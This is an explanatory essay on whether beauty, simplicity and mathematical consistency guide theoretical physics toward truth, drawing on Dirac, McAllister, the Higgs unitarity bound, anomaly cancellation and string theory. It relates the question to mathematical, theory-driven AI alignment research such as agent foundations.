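# Elegance and beauty as research guides in theoretical physics, and what the case implies for theory-driven AI alignment

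## What elegance means in physics and what alignment theory is

Theoretical physicists often prefer one theory to another because it is simpler, more symmetrical or more elegant in a way they find hard to define. When experiments are frequent, this preference does little harm, because a beautiful but false theory will sooner or later fail a test. But can a sense of beauty keep researchers from going wrong in a field that can rarely test its ideas?

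The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder brought the question to a wide public in 2018 with *Lost in Math*, in which she blames the recent lack of discoveries in fundamental physics on her colleagues' trust in beauty. The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, in his review *Has elegance betrayed physics?* (2018), agreed that the field had a problem but found her explanation odd. Commentators on artificial intelligence make a similar complaint about the mathematical theory of how very capable AI systems would behave, a much younger subject whose researchers mostly work without experiments.

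### The Standard Model and the reach of a collider

Particle physicists have been trying to get beyond the Standard Model, a set of equations completed in the 1970s. It covers 25 elementary particles, by the science journalist Natalie Wolchover's count in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*. It also covers three of the four fundamental forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. The fourth is gravity, and nobody has managed to fit general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, into the same framework, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, notes in *The Standard Model*. The model also doesn't explain what dark matter is or what happened to the antimatter after the Big Bang. Yet it agrees with almost every measurement anyone has made, so theorists have good reasons to think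 it is incomplete but very little data about what should replace it.

Physicists look for new particles mainly by smashing known ones together. By Einstein's equation $E = mc^2$, the energy of a collision can turn into the mass of new particles, so a collision with energy $E$ can produce nothing heavier than $E/c^2$. Physicists therefore quote masses in units of energy. The basic unit is the electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and a GeV is a billion electronvolts. A proton has a mass of 0.94 GeV. The Higgs boson, the last particle of the Standard Model to be discovered, has a mass of about 125 GeV. Experimenters found it in 2012 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around. In its latest run, the LHC collided protons at 13,600 GeV. In practice, the heaviest particles it can find are much lighter than that, because protons are made of smaller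 particles and a collision between two of these uses only part of the total energy. When a search finds nothing, the particle may not exist, or it may be too heavy for the machine to produce.

Gravity between single particles is normally too weak to matter, but at the Planck scale physicists can no longer ignore it and need a quantum theory of gravity. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the corresponding energy as 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV, roughly 900 trillion times the collision energy of the LHC. New particles might have masses anywhere in that gap, and Wolchover points out that physicists have no reason to expect them just above the LHC's energy. Bigger machines take decades to build. According to CERN's *What is an accelerator?*, its scientists were already imagining a successor to their previous collider in 1984, twenty-four years before the LHC started. The LHC is not producing collisions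 at present. Its last proton run ended on 16 May 2026, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026), and CERN expects the upgraded machine to start in 2030. The upgrade will greatly increase the number of collisions but hardly change their energy.

### What physicists call beautiful

For her book, Hossenfelder interviewed about a dozen theorists and found that they largely agree on what they mean by beauty. In a blog post, *What do physicists mean when they say the laws of nature are beautiful?* (2018), she sorts their answers into simplicity, naturalness and elegance. A slightly finer division is useful because a theory can have one of these qualities and lack another.

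A simple theory starts from few assumptions. The standard example is general relativity, whose central equation, in its form of 1915, is

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\, T_{\mu\nu}.$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side the energy and momentum of whatever is in them. The only constants are the speed of light $c$ and Newton's gravitational constant $G$. Physicists had already measured both, so Einstein could make predictions at once, as the physicist Matt Strassler explains in *Chapter 5, Endnote 8*, an online note to one of his books. Strassler adds that the equation needs an extra term, $\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}$, to describe our universe, and that astronomers had to measure the new constant $\Lambda$ in 1998. Hossenfelder separates this kind of simplicity from Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two theories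 that achieve the same thing. A physicist who expects the laws of nature to be simple in absolute terms, and not just simpler than a rival theory, assumes more.

Symmetry means that something can change while something else stays the same. When a circle turns about its centre, every point moves, but the circle looks the same. *Why is physics beautiful?*, an essay in the *Inquirer*, gives an example from special relativity, in which the fundamental laws are the same for an observer moving at constant velocity as for one standing still.

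Unification means explaining phenomena that look unrelated with a single theory. Physicists in the nineteenth century found that electricity and magnetism are aspects of one force. Steven Weinberg shared a Nobel Prize in 1979 for helping to show that this force and the weak force both come from a deeper one. The journalist John Horgan writes in *Steven Weinberg's Pointless Final Theory* that this success encouraged physicists to look for a unified theory of everything.

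Elegance can also mean inevitability, the impression that no part of a theory could have been otherwise. Hossenfelder's interviewees often called it rigidity. The favourite example is string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. If a theorist writes down equations for a string moving through curved space and time and requires their quantum version to be self-consistent, the result is an equation for gravity that matches Einstein's when gravity is weak. A theory of point particles yields no such equation. An essay on beauty in science in *Physics Today* quotes the art critic Roger Fry, who held that recognising inevitability in thought normally brings pleasure, and string theorists understandably felt that pleasure. But Strassler notes that string theory also allows a gigantic variety of possible universes and does not specify which one is ours.

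Naturalness is the most technical item on the list, and much of the later trouble involves it. It is the expectation that a theory's parameters need no unexplained, very precise adjustment to match what physicists observe. Such adjustment is called fine-tuning, and physicists often state it as a ratio, such as one part in a thousand. Pure numbers in a natural theory should generally be neither much larger nor much smaller than 1, unless a symmetry or some other mechanism explains the exception. The Higgs boson seems to break this rule badly. Its mass is a factor of about 10¹⁷ below the Planck scale, although quantum effects should raise it, and the problem of explaining this gap is called the hierarchy problem. For decades the most popular solution was supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' effects on the Higgs mass would largely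 cancel those of the known particles.

Writers on physics disagree about whether naturalness is a kind of beauty. In *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009), Alexei Grinbaum collected passages in which physicists call it an "aesthetic criterion" or a "question of aesthetics". A 2019 thesis, *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, instead defends naturalness as autonomy of scales, the idea that physics at low energies should not depend delicately on what happens at vastly higher ones. On that reading, naturalness has little to do with taste. The two positions are closer than they look, because Grinbaum's physicists are describing how the principle strikes them, while the thesis is about what justifies it.

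The principle's force matters more, and it depends on whether the principle is an aesthetic criterion or a consistency constraint. An aesthetic criterion is a reason for preferring a theory that rests on its elegance, symmetry, simplicity or naturalness, and not on data or logical necessity. A consistency constraint is a requirement that a theory not contradict itself or established results. A theory that gives some event a probability of 1.2 fails this requirement, however elegant its equations. Naturalness is an aesthetic criterion even if the thesis is right, because a fine-tuned theory contradicts neither itself nor any measurement. Inevitability involves both, since the pleasure is aesthetic but is often caused by a consistency constraint. The Standard Model satisfies its consistency constraints very well but scores poorly for beauty in Hossenfelder's summary, where general relativity,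 supersymmetry and string theory all score high.

### Pursuit, acceptance and external correction

Pursuing an idea means deciding that it is worth working on, while accepting it means deciding that it is true. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who drew it in 1977 to resolve a puzzle. A new theory nearly always has less evidence than the established one, and it would never gain enough to compete if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory. Scientists do work on new theories, so either they are regularly irrational or their reasons for working on a theory differ from their reasons for believing it.

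Whether a theory is worth working on is a separate question from whether to believe it. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research favoured stomach acid as the cause. Their idea was worth investigating before there was enough evidence to believe it. The mathematician David Hilbert, by contrast, solved the main problems of the theory of invariants so thoroughly that everybody accepted the result and there was little left to work on.

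A starker recent case comes from particle physics, where some theorists had suggested that matter and antimatter repel each other gravitationally. This would contradict general relativity, and hardly anyone expected them to be right, but CERN tested the idea anyway. According to King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, the laboratory was already producing antimatter for other purposes, and the test was simple in conception. The experimenters would trap some antimatter, open the container at top and bottom, and count how much left each way. If antimatter falls like ordinary matter, about 80% should leave through the bottom. They reported in 2023 that the probability of their data under full-strength repulsion was below 10⁻¹⁵. King argues that the hypothesis was worth pursuing because it was cheap to test, although it was neither plausible nor pretty.

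So beauty might be a decent reason to pursue a theory but a poor reason to accept it. Something close to this is a respectable position among philosophers. Heather Douglas, whom Fischer discusses, counts simplicity and explanatory power among the values that matter when deciding whether to pursue a theory, and ties acceptance more closely to consistency and agreement with data. In *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield calls it sensible, "even mandatory", to use other criteria when evidence cannot decide between rival theories. Cabrera, writing about string theory, complains that both its attackers and its defenders confuse whether the theory is justified with whether it merits work.

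Beauty can still harm a field when it guides only which ideas researchers pursue, and not which they accept. A field has limited people and time, so if most of them pursue the same attractive idea, the others go undeveloped. Researchers working on an idea also find it hard to tell when to stop. Laudan advised pursuing whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. Fischer applies this advice to particle physics and gets no clear answer, because the field's record looks weak since 2012 but very strong over the last century, and Laudan never specified how far back to look.

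A field in that situation needs external correction, meaning any check that can show a researcher to be wrong whatever colleagues think. Peer review, citations and prizes do not qualify, because the people who give them may share the researcher's taste. There are three kinds of external correction.

Experiment is the most familiar way to correct a theoretical claim. The antimatter test ruled out repulsive gravity, but a different result would have counted against general relativity just as readily. The weakness of experiments is that they can only correct claims about things that somebody can build, find or observe.

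Mathematicians can use proofs to find their mistakes without running experiments. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, however popular it is, and computers can now check many proofs line by line. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, not that the definitions describe anything in the world.

In a scored forecast, someone writes down a probability $p$ before an event and compares it with the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A common penalty is $(p - o)^2$, the Brier score. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Luck affects a single forecast too much for it to show how good the forecaster is, but a few hundred forecasts are enough to reveal overconfidence.

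### Alignment and its theorists

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. According to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the core difficulty is that the techniques in use rely on people supervising models, and people will not be able to reliably supervise a system more capable than they are. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. Others do conceptual alignment work, which relies mainly on argument, definition and proof. For example, they might ask what it would mean for a system to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct it or switch it off, and whether a system that pursues a goal efficiently could be corrigible.

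Agent foundations is the most mathematical part of this work. It aims for a general theory of goal-directed systems, or agents, whatever they are made of. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He writes that he has never felt he needed to run an experiment next. The powerful agents that worry him do not exist, building one to study it would be reckless, and in his view current AI models do not show the phenomenon he is after. He believes that researchers already have the information they need but do not understand it. His favoured precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about it, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

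Altair also says that he and his colleagues do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. This matters for the comparison with physics because researchers have to make that choice largely by research taste, a trained sense of which problems and ideas are promising that is often hard to put into words. Once a researcher has defined an agent, a proof can correct claims about agents defined that way, but it cannot show that the definition was a good one, and this way of working does not involve experiments.

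Physicists rely on research taste too. *Has theoretical physics been betrayed by elegant mathematics?* (2019), a review for the American Physical Society, retells Weinberg's favorable account of it. In his account, a breeder who calls a racehorse beautiful is trying to express tacit knowledge that the horse has the qualities that tend to win races, rather than judging its aesthetics. That is plausible for breeders, who watch a great many races. A long reply to Altair's post raises the worry for alignment, arguing that people overrate elegance because they hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and almost never about the far larger amount that did not.

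## Arguments for and against treating beauty as a sign of truth

Some of the best physicists of the twentieth century made a much stronger claim than Weinberg's horse breeder analogy does. They thought beauty could show that a theory was true, or at least close to the truth, even when measurements disagreed with it.

### Dirac, Einstein and Wigner

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. In *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, Dirac (1963) retells a story he heard from Erwin Schrödinger, who had been looking for a beautiful generalisation of the idea that particles behave like waves. Schrödinger found an equation for the electron that respected special relativity, but it gave the wrong results for the hydrogen atom, and he dropped the work for some months. Then he noticed that a cruder version, without relativity,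 agreed with the data, and he published that one. The first equation had failed because it left out the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum that nobody knew about yet. Dirac concluded that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, because a discrepancy may come from some minor feature that later work will clear up.

The story supports Dirac less well than he thought. Schrödinger's first equation, now called the Klein-Gordon equation, is right for particles without spin, but electrons have spin. Its disagreement with measurements of hydrogen was therefore evidence that it was wrong for electrons. Dirac found the correct relativistic equation for the electron in 1928. Schrödinger would still have done well to keep working on his equation, so the story does support using beauty to choose which theories to pursue. In an article on Dirac, the philosopher of science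 McAllister notes that many writers accept only this part of the claim, letting beauty guide research but not the evaluation of theories.

Dirac did use beauty to evaluate theories, and he rejected some for being ugly. His main target was quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. Its equations give infinite values for the electron's mass and charge, and physicists replace these with the measured values before finishing a calculation. By the end of the 1940s, its predictions matched experiments to within a few parts per million. According to McAllister's *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), Dirac said in 1950 that he might have believed the new ideas "if they had not been so ugly". Quantum electrodynamics is now part of the Standard Model. In the 1963 article, Dirac also guessed that a future theory would derive Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum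 effects, from the electron's charge and the speed of light. He thought it unlikely that the theory would derive the charge instead, because that would put a square root into the basic equations. More than sixty years later, physicists have no theory that derives Planck's constant this way.

Albert Einstein had similar confidence in general relativity. When measurements of starlight bending near the Sun differed from his prediction by up to 10 per cent, he replied that this was not particularly important, because the theory's main significance was how greatly it simplified the basis of physics. McAllister links this attitude to a distinction in Einstein's autobiographical notes. A theory must agree with the facts, but it should also rest on few arbitrary assumptions. Newton, for example, assumed that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Suppose instead that gravity comes from a potential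 $\phi$ that obeys Laplace's equation, $\nabla^2 \phi = 0$, in empty space. The simplest solution that is the same in every direction and varies with distance is $\phi \propto 1/r$. Differentiating it gives a force proportional to $1/r^2$, so the square no longer has to be assumed separately.

Einstein also had empirical grounds for his confidence in general relativity. In 1915 he had already used it to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not account for, and he had no adjustable constant to force the agreement. Quantum mechanics is a better test of his taste. McAllister argues that Einstein rejected it on aesthetic grounds despite its empirical success, which has continued since.

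A more general argument starts from the success of mathematics in physics. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, observed that mathematicians choose their advanced concepts largely for formal beauty and for the clever arguments they permit. Nothing in everyday experience suggests complex numbers, for example, yet quantum mechanics can hardly do without them. Physicists' equations also seem to be more accurate and apply more widely than the evidence behind them would suggest. Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4 per cent, but it turned out to be accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Werner Heisenberg's rules for quantum mechanics made no sense for the helium atom, but the matrix theory built on them gave the atom's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million.

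Wigner called this a miracle, and it is probably the best evidence that mathematical taste has some connection with the world. But it gives little help in choosing between two theories that are both mathematical. Wigner warned that theories physicists know to be false can be "alarmingly accurate". His main example treats the electrons in a metal as if they moved freely, a crude approximation that still describes most properties of metals very well. He thought Einstein's remark that physicists accept only beautiful theories could at best explain what they are willing to believe, not why the theories are so accurate.

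### Simplicity and prior probability

There is a better argument for simplicity as a sign of truth than for beauty in general. Many philosophers and statisticians think that simpler hypotheses should have higher prior probabilities, meaning probabilities before the evidence comes in. One reason is that there are so many long hypotheses that they have to be improbable on average. Suppose that each hypothesis is a string of zeros and ones. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, and the probabilities of competing hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. If all strings of the same length get the same probability, each can have at most $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten digits and one in a million for twenty.

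This doesn't settle any particular case, because without the assumption of equal shares, a given twenty-digit hypothesis can be more probable than a given ten-digit one, as long as all the probabilities add up to no more than 1. The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language it is written in. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that a layman finds the equation for diffusion less simple than "it oozes", while a physicist thinks the opposite.

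Simple theories can also gain an advantage from evidence. Suppose an experiment has 100 possible results. A rigid theory allows only two of them and gives each a probability of 0.5. A theory with many adjustable constants spreads its probability evenly, giving each result 0.01. If one of the two results occurs, the evidence favours the rigid theory by 50 to 1, even if both theories were equally probable beforehand. That is a good reason to like the rigidity that Hossenfelder's interviewees admired, but a theory gains this advantage only after somebody has done the experiment.

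Neither argument extends to elegance. McAllister points out that a theory can be simple in many ways, and that one kind of simplicity doesn't guarantee another. Copernicus described the planets' orbits with circles, each of which needs only one number to fix its size and shape. Kepler's ellipses need two numbers each, but he used fewer ellipses than Copernicus used circles, so each system is simpler in one respect. Similarly, Newton's theory of gravity has fewer equations than Einstein's, but Weinberg found Einstein's more beautiful because less of it could have been different. Supersymmetry adds a symmetry but roughly doubles the number of particles. McAllister accepts that, other things being equal, more simplicity of a given kind counts in a theory's favour. But he finds no logical argument for preferring one kind to another, so that preference has to rest on the historical record.

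Dirac (1939) defended beauty in much the same way. In his lecture *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics*, he said that there was no logical reason why mathematical reasoning should lead to new physics, but that physicists had learned from practice that it did.

### Taste as a summary of past successes

McAllister turned the appeal to experience into a theory of where scientists' taste comes from, which he calls the aesthetic induction. Scientists come to find a feature beautiful, such as a kind of symmetry, when theories that have it succeed by empirical standards like agreement with data. They usually don't notice why they find it beautiful, and they then favour new theories that share it. In McAllister's model, the weight $W_P$ that scientists give a feature $P$ when they judge a theory's beauty is proportional to $E_P$, the degree of empirical success they credit to all their current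 and recent theories with that feature.

His best illustration is the nineteenth-century taste for mechanical models. Physicists had explained heat, elasticity and fluid flow by the motion of matter, and by 1884 Lord Kelvin was saying that to understand a subject was to be able to make a mechanical model of it. James Clerk Maxwell had explained light and magnetism with imaginary wheels and vortices. But as physicists discovered more electromagnetic effects, the models became extremely complicated, and most physicists eventually gave them up for theories that treated the fields as basic.

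Taste changes slowly in this model because $E_P$ covers a group of theories. If nine theories with a feature have succeeded and a tenth fails, the feature's success rate is still 90 per cent. New theories can therefore look ugly at first and beautiful later. Weinberg told Hossenfelder that physicists' sense of beauty has changed and that they now look for rigidity, according to Math Scholar's *Does beautiful mathematics lead physics astray?*.

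If McAllister is right, a physicist's taste is a rough summary of past evidence, and ignoring it would be foolish. But that summary changes only when someone tests a theory. If researchers keep proposing theories with feature $P$ that nobody can test, both $E_P$ and $W_P$ stay where the last tests left them. The researchers may trust their taste as much as ever, although it reflects a record that is decades old and perhaps concerns a different range of energies.

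The philosopher Theo Kuipers, in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, divides the aesthetic induction into two processes. One is the inference that because successful theories have had a certain feature, the next one probably will too. The other is a feeling, related to people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. The inference needs successes, but repetition alone might strengthen the feeling. In a field without tests, researchers could therefore grow fonder of an idea without learning whether it is true.

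Kuipers is still fairly optimistic about beauty. He argues that if the true theory has a certain beautiful feature, a theory with that feature gets something right that a rival without it gets wrong. This counts in its favour as much as explaining one more experimental law. But it is hard to establish that the true theory has the feature. Physicists establish a law by generalising from repeatable experiments, whereas to establish the feature they have to generalise from successful theories, which is much riskier. McAllister is more doubtful. He thinks the aesthetic induction would find a reliable link between beauty and success if one existed and scientists kept using the induction long enough, but he sees little evidence that they have found one in any science.

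Other philosophers doubt that taste always follows success. Montano (2013), in *Beauty in science*, accepts that some preferences, such as the one for mechanical models, have risen and fallen much as McAllister describes. But he objects that scientists have prized simplicity since ancient Greece, through every change of theory, and have never come to like complexity, although complicated theories have often succeeded. The Standard Model is one of the most successful theories in the history of science, and many physicists still call it ugly. If taste lags behind success, that might explain a decade or two of this, but hardly half a century. The objection means that McAllister's theory explains only some of scientists' tastes. It does not support Dirac either, because a taste for simplicity that does not depend on which theories succeed cannot be a summary of past successes. Ivanova, in *Aesthetic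 Values in Science*, reports the philosopher Cain Todd's more basic doubt that scientists who praise a theory's beauty are making aesthetic judgements at all. They may only mean that it is useful or fits the data.

### How much elegance can add

Suppose that taste does carry some information. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference it makes. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 candidate hypotheses is true, and 90 per cent of the true ones are elegant but only 5 per cent of the false ones. The probability that an elegant hypothesis is true is then

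$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{elegant}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 per cent. It may be easier to see with whole numbers. Out of 100,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and 90 of these are elegant. Of the 99,900 false ones, 4,995 are elegant. A physicist who picks an elegant hypothesis at random is choosing from 5,085, and nearly all of them are false.

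Elegance is still very useful in this example, because an elegant hypothesis is almost eighteen times as likely to be true as one picked at random. Without a sense of elegance, a physicist should investigate a hypothesis only if a success would be worth more than 1,000 times the resources spent investigating it. With one, the figure falls to about 57. Elegance can therefore easily justify pursuing a hypothesis, but it is far from enough to justify accepting it. To raise the probability from 1.8 to 95 per cent, the physicist would need an experimental result about 1,050 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

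The example also favours elegance by assuming that few false hypotheses are elegant. Theorists who value elegance try to produce elegant hypotheses and are good at it. If half of the false hypotheses were elegant, the chance that an elegant hypothesis is true would drop to about 0.18 per cent, not much better than picking at random.

### Elegant ideas that failed

Kepler's first theory of the planets shows that an elegant theory can be convincing and still be wrong. Astronomers in 1596 knew of six planets, and there are exactly five regular solids, shapes such as the cube whose faces are all identical regular polygons. Kepler proposed that the planets' spheres were nested with one solid in each of the five gaps, which explained both the number of planets and their distances. A cube between Saturn and Jupiter puts Jupiter at 0.58 of Saturn's distance from the Sun, close to the real figure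 of about 0.54. The dodecahedron between Mars and the Earth fits less well, putting the Earth at 0.79 of Mars's distance when the real figure is 0.66, although Kepler improved the fit by giving the spheres some thickness. In 1781 William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, which the theory had no room for. There was no law of the kind Kepler was looking for, because the number and spacing of the planets depend on how the solar system happened to form. His later idea that planets move in ellipses has lasted, although astronomers at the time found ellipses much less attractive than circles.

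Kelvin proposed in 1867 that atoms are vortex rings, like smoke rings, in the ether, a fluid that physicists believed filled all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such a ring would last forever in a fluid without friction, so the theory explained why atoms are permanent. Different knots in the rings could account for the different elements. The physicist Oliver Lodge, quoted by McAllister, wrote of the theory in 1883 that "one may almost dare to say that it deserves to be true". But nobody managed to derive the properties of actual elements from it, and physicists later gave up the ether too. The tables of knots that Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait drew up as part of this work did help to found the mathematical theory of knots.

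The most instructive failure is the theory Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are parts of a single force with a symmetry called SU(5). The known matter particles fitted neatly into the scheme, and it explained why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, which is a coincidence in the Standard Model. It also implied that protons decay. In the simplest version, theorists expected an average lifetime of roughly 10³¹ years or less. A large tank of water contains about 10³³ protons, so about 100 or more should decay every year. Experiments with such tanks began in the early 1980s and found no decays. The lower limit on the lifetime for the decay that the simplest version favours is now above 10³⁴ years. This rules out the simplest version but not unification in general, because theorists can lengthen the predicted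 lifetime by adding particles or using a larger symmetry.

Defenders of beauty can answer with their own list of successes, including general relativity and Dirac's equation for the electron, which led him to predict antimatter before anyone had seen it. Neither list gives a success rate. To find out whether elegance is a sign of truth, a historian would need to know how many theories were elegant and true, elegant and false, inelegant and true, and inelegant and false. The famous cases are a poor sample of all four groups, and most elegant ideas that failed were probably never published.

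Theories are also hard to classify. Ivanova lists Newton's mechanics among the beautiful theories that turned out to be false, but it is still extremely accurate for most purposes, so someone else could fairly count it as a success. If McAllister is right that success itself makes theories look beautiful, a historian who judges their elegance today will count too many successful theories as beautiful. For a fair count, physicists would have to rate each theory's elegance before anyone tested it, and keep the ratings of the theories that failed.

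## Mathematical consistency as a guide, from the Higgs boson to string theory

Physicists can use a theory they find ugly, as they do with the Standard Model, but they have to change one that gives some event a probability above one. They have used such consistency requirements to work out that their theories were missing particles, including the top quark, years before experimenters found them. String theorists also rely on consistency, but at energies where there are hardly any measurements to check a theory against.

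### Why W bosons needed something like the Higgs

The W boson carries the weak force and has a mass of about 80 GeV. Its spin can point in three ways relative to its motion, and for one of these, called longitudinal, scattering gets stronger as the energy rises. Physicists describe scattering with an amplitude, a number whose square gives a probability. In the Standard Model without a Higgs boson, the amplitude for a positive and a negative longitudinal W to scatter off each other at high energy is roughly

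$$A \approx \frac{s+t}{v^2}, \qquad t = -\tfrac{s}{2}(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $s$ is the square of the collision energy, $\theta$ is the scattering angle and $v$ is 246 GeV, a figure physicists get from the measured strength of the weak force.

To compare this with the limits on probability, they split the amplitude into parts with definite angular momentum. The part with none is, in the notation of *On Higgs mass generation mechanism in the Standard Model*,

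$$a_0 = \frac{1}{32\pi}\int_{-1}^{1} A \; d(\cos\theta).$$

For probabilities to add up to one, the size of $a_0$ cannot exceed 1. The amplitude gives $a_0 = s/(32\pi v^2)$, which reaches 1 at a collision energy of $\sqrt{32\pi}\,v$, or about 2,500 GeV. Stricter versions of the test give a limit below 2,000 GeV.

A Higgs boson adds a contribution of its own that cancels the growth. Well above the Higgs mass $M_H$, the size of $a_0$ levels off at $M_H^2/(8\pi v^2)$, which stays below 1 only if $M_H$ is less than about 1,200 GeV. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker tightened the limit by including collisions that involve Z bosons and Higgs bosons as well. Their bound, as *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* gives it, is

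$$M_H \le \left(\frac{8\pi\sqrt{2}}{3G_F}\right)^{1/2} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ GeV},$$

where $G_F$ is the Fermi constant, another way of expressing the strength of the weak force.

The calculation is an approximation that works only while the particles interact weakly. A Higgs above 1,000 GeV would have made the approximation fail, but it would not have made nature contradictory. W and Z bosons would have interacted strongly at around that energy, which would itself have been a discovery. *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* (2009) therefore listed the possibilities as a Higgs boson, strong scattering or some other new physics, at energies not much above 1,000 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider could reach those energies, so physicists knew before it started that, given enough collisions, it should find at least one of these.

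Consistency required that something cancel the growth of the amplitudes, but physicists did not know that it would be a Higgs boson until the experiment found one. Some theorists disliked the Higgs and had worked out alternatives such as technicolor, in which a new strong force does the same job. With the measured Higgs mass of 125 GeV, the largest of the amplitudes that Lee, Quigg and Thacker considered levels off at about 0.015, far below the limit.

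Supersymmetry had no guarantee of this kind. Every probability stays below one even if the Higgs mass is finely tuned, so the collider could fail to find the partner particles, as it has so far, without any mathematical contradiction. The next collider has no such guarantee either, because with a Higgs this light the weak force stays weak at all energies.

### Anomaly cancellation and the missing quarks

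A symmetry in a theory's equations sometimes disappears when physicists include quantum effects. They call this an anomaly, and it is often harmless. But the forces of the Standard Model depend on gauge symmetries, which exclude impossible states such as light waves that vibrate along their direction of travel. An anomaly in a gauge symmetry lets those states back in, so the probabilities no longer add up to one.

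The dangerous quantum effects are processes in which three force carriers attach to a loop of matter particles. Each kind of particle contributes the product of its charges under the three forces. Left-handed particles count positively and right-handed ones negatively, where handedness describes how a particle's spin lines up with its motion. The theory is consistent only if

$$\sum_{\text{left}} q_1 q_2 q_3 - \sum_{\text{right}} q_1 q_2 q_3 = 0$$

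for every combination of forces.

One combination is simple enough to check by hand. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, which it groups in pairs called doublets. If two of the three carriers belong to the weak force, every doublet contributes the same weak charges, and only the third charge, called hypercharge, makes a difference. A doublet's hypercharge is the average electric charge of its two members. The up quark (2/3) and the down quark (−1/3) average 1/6, while the neutrino (0) and the electron (−1) average −1/2. Each quark comes in three varieties, known as colours, so the total for this family of particles is

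$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

Neither the quarks nor the electron and neutrino would pass the test alone. A harder check uses three hypercharges and includes the right-handed particles, whose hypercharge equals their electric charge:

$$6\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3 + 2\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 - 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 - 3\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 - (-1)^3 = 0.$$

Claude Bouchiat, John Iliopoulos and Philippe Meyer pointed out in 1972 that quarks and leptons (the electron, its heavier relatives and the neutrinos) cancel each other in this way. Physicists then knew of two lepton doublets, one containing the electron and the other the muon, but only three quarks, the up, down and strange. The muon's doublet adds another −1/2, so cancellation required a second quark doublet, with a partner for the strange quark. Other theorists had already proposed this partner, the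 charm quark, for a different reason, and experimenters found it in 1974.

Anomaly cancellation soon pointed to another missing quark. Experimenters found a third charged lepton, the tau, in 1975 and a fifth quark, the bottom, in 1977. The tau's doublet contributed −1/2, and the obvious way to cancel it was to give the bottom quark a partner. Physicists at Fermilab found this partner, the top quark, in 1995. The search took so long partly because anomaly cancellation doesn't fix masses. The top is about 40 times as heavy as the bottom, and several earlier colliders had too little energy to produce it.

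These arguments worked because each combined a consistency requirement with measurements. Lee, Quigg and Thacker started from the known strength of the weak force, and the argument for the top quark started from a tau lepton that experimenters had already seen. A theory's consistency with itself is much less informative and, as Hossenfelder (2018) notes in *Screams for Explanation*, does not imply empirical support. Newton's mechanics is internally consistent but wrong at high speeds. Many different theories can also usually satisfy the same consistency constraint. The sum above is zero for each complete family, so a universe with one or four families would satisfy the constraint as well as ours, which has three.

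### String theory after 1984

String theory had few followers in the early 1980s. It requires ten dimensions of space and time, so theorists had to suppose that six of them are curled up too small to see. The theory also seemed likely to have anomalies, because the weak force distinguishes left from right and theories that do this are prone to them. *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026) recounts how Michael Green and John Schwarz showed in 1984 that the terms that would cause anomalies cancel.

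In ten dimensions, the loops that cause the anomaly have six force carriers attached instead of three, and some of these can be gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity. Part of the anomaly disappears only if the theory has exactly 496 force carriers besides gravity. The symmetry SO(32) has 32 × 31/2 = 496, and E₈ × E₈ has 248 + 248 = 496. The rest of the anomaly cancels against the effect of another field, which string theory already contains. Nobody had designed string theory to cancel the anomaly, and many physicists took up the theory as a result.

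Green and Schwarz's argument resembles the one for the top quark, but nobody had observed ten dimensions or 496 force carriers. They had removed a strong reason to think string theory was impossible, which made it much more worth pursuing, but they had not shown that any measurement required strings.

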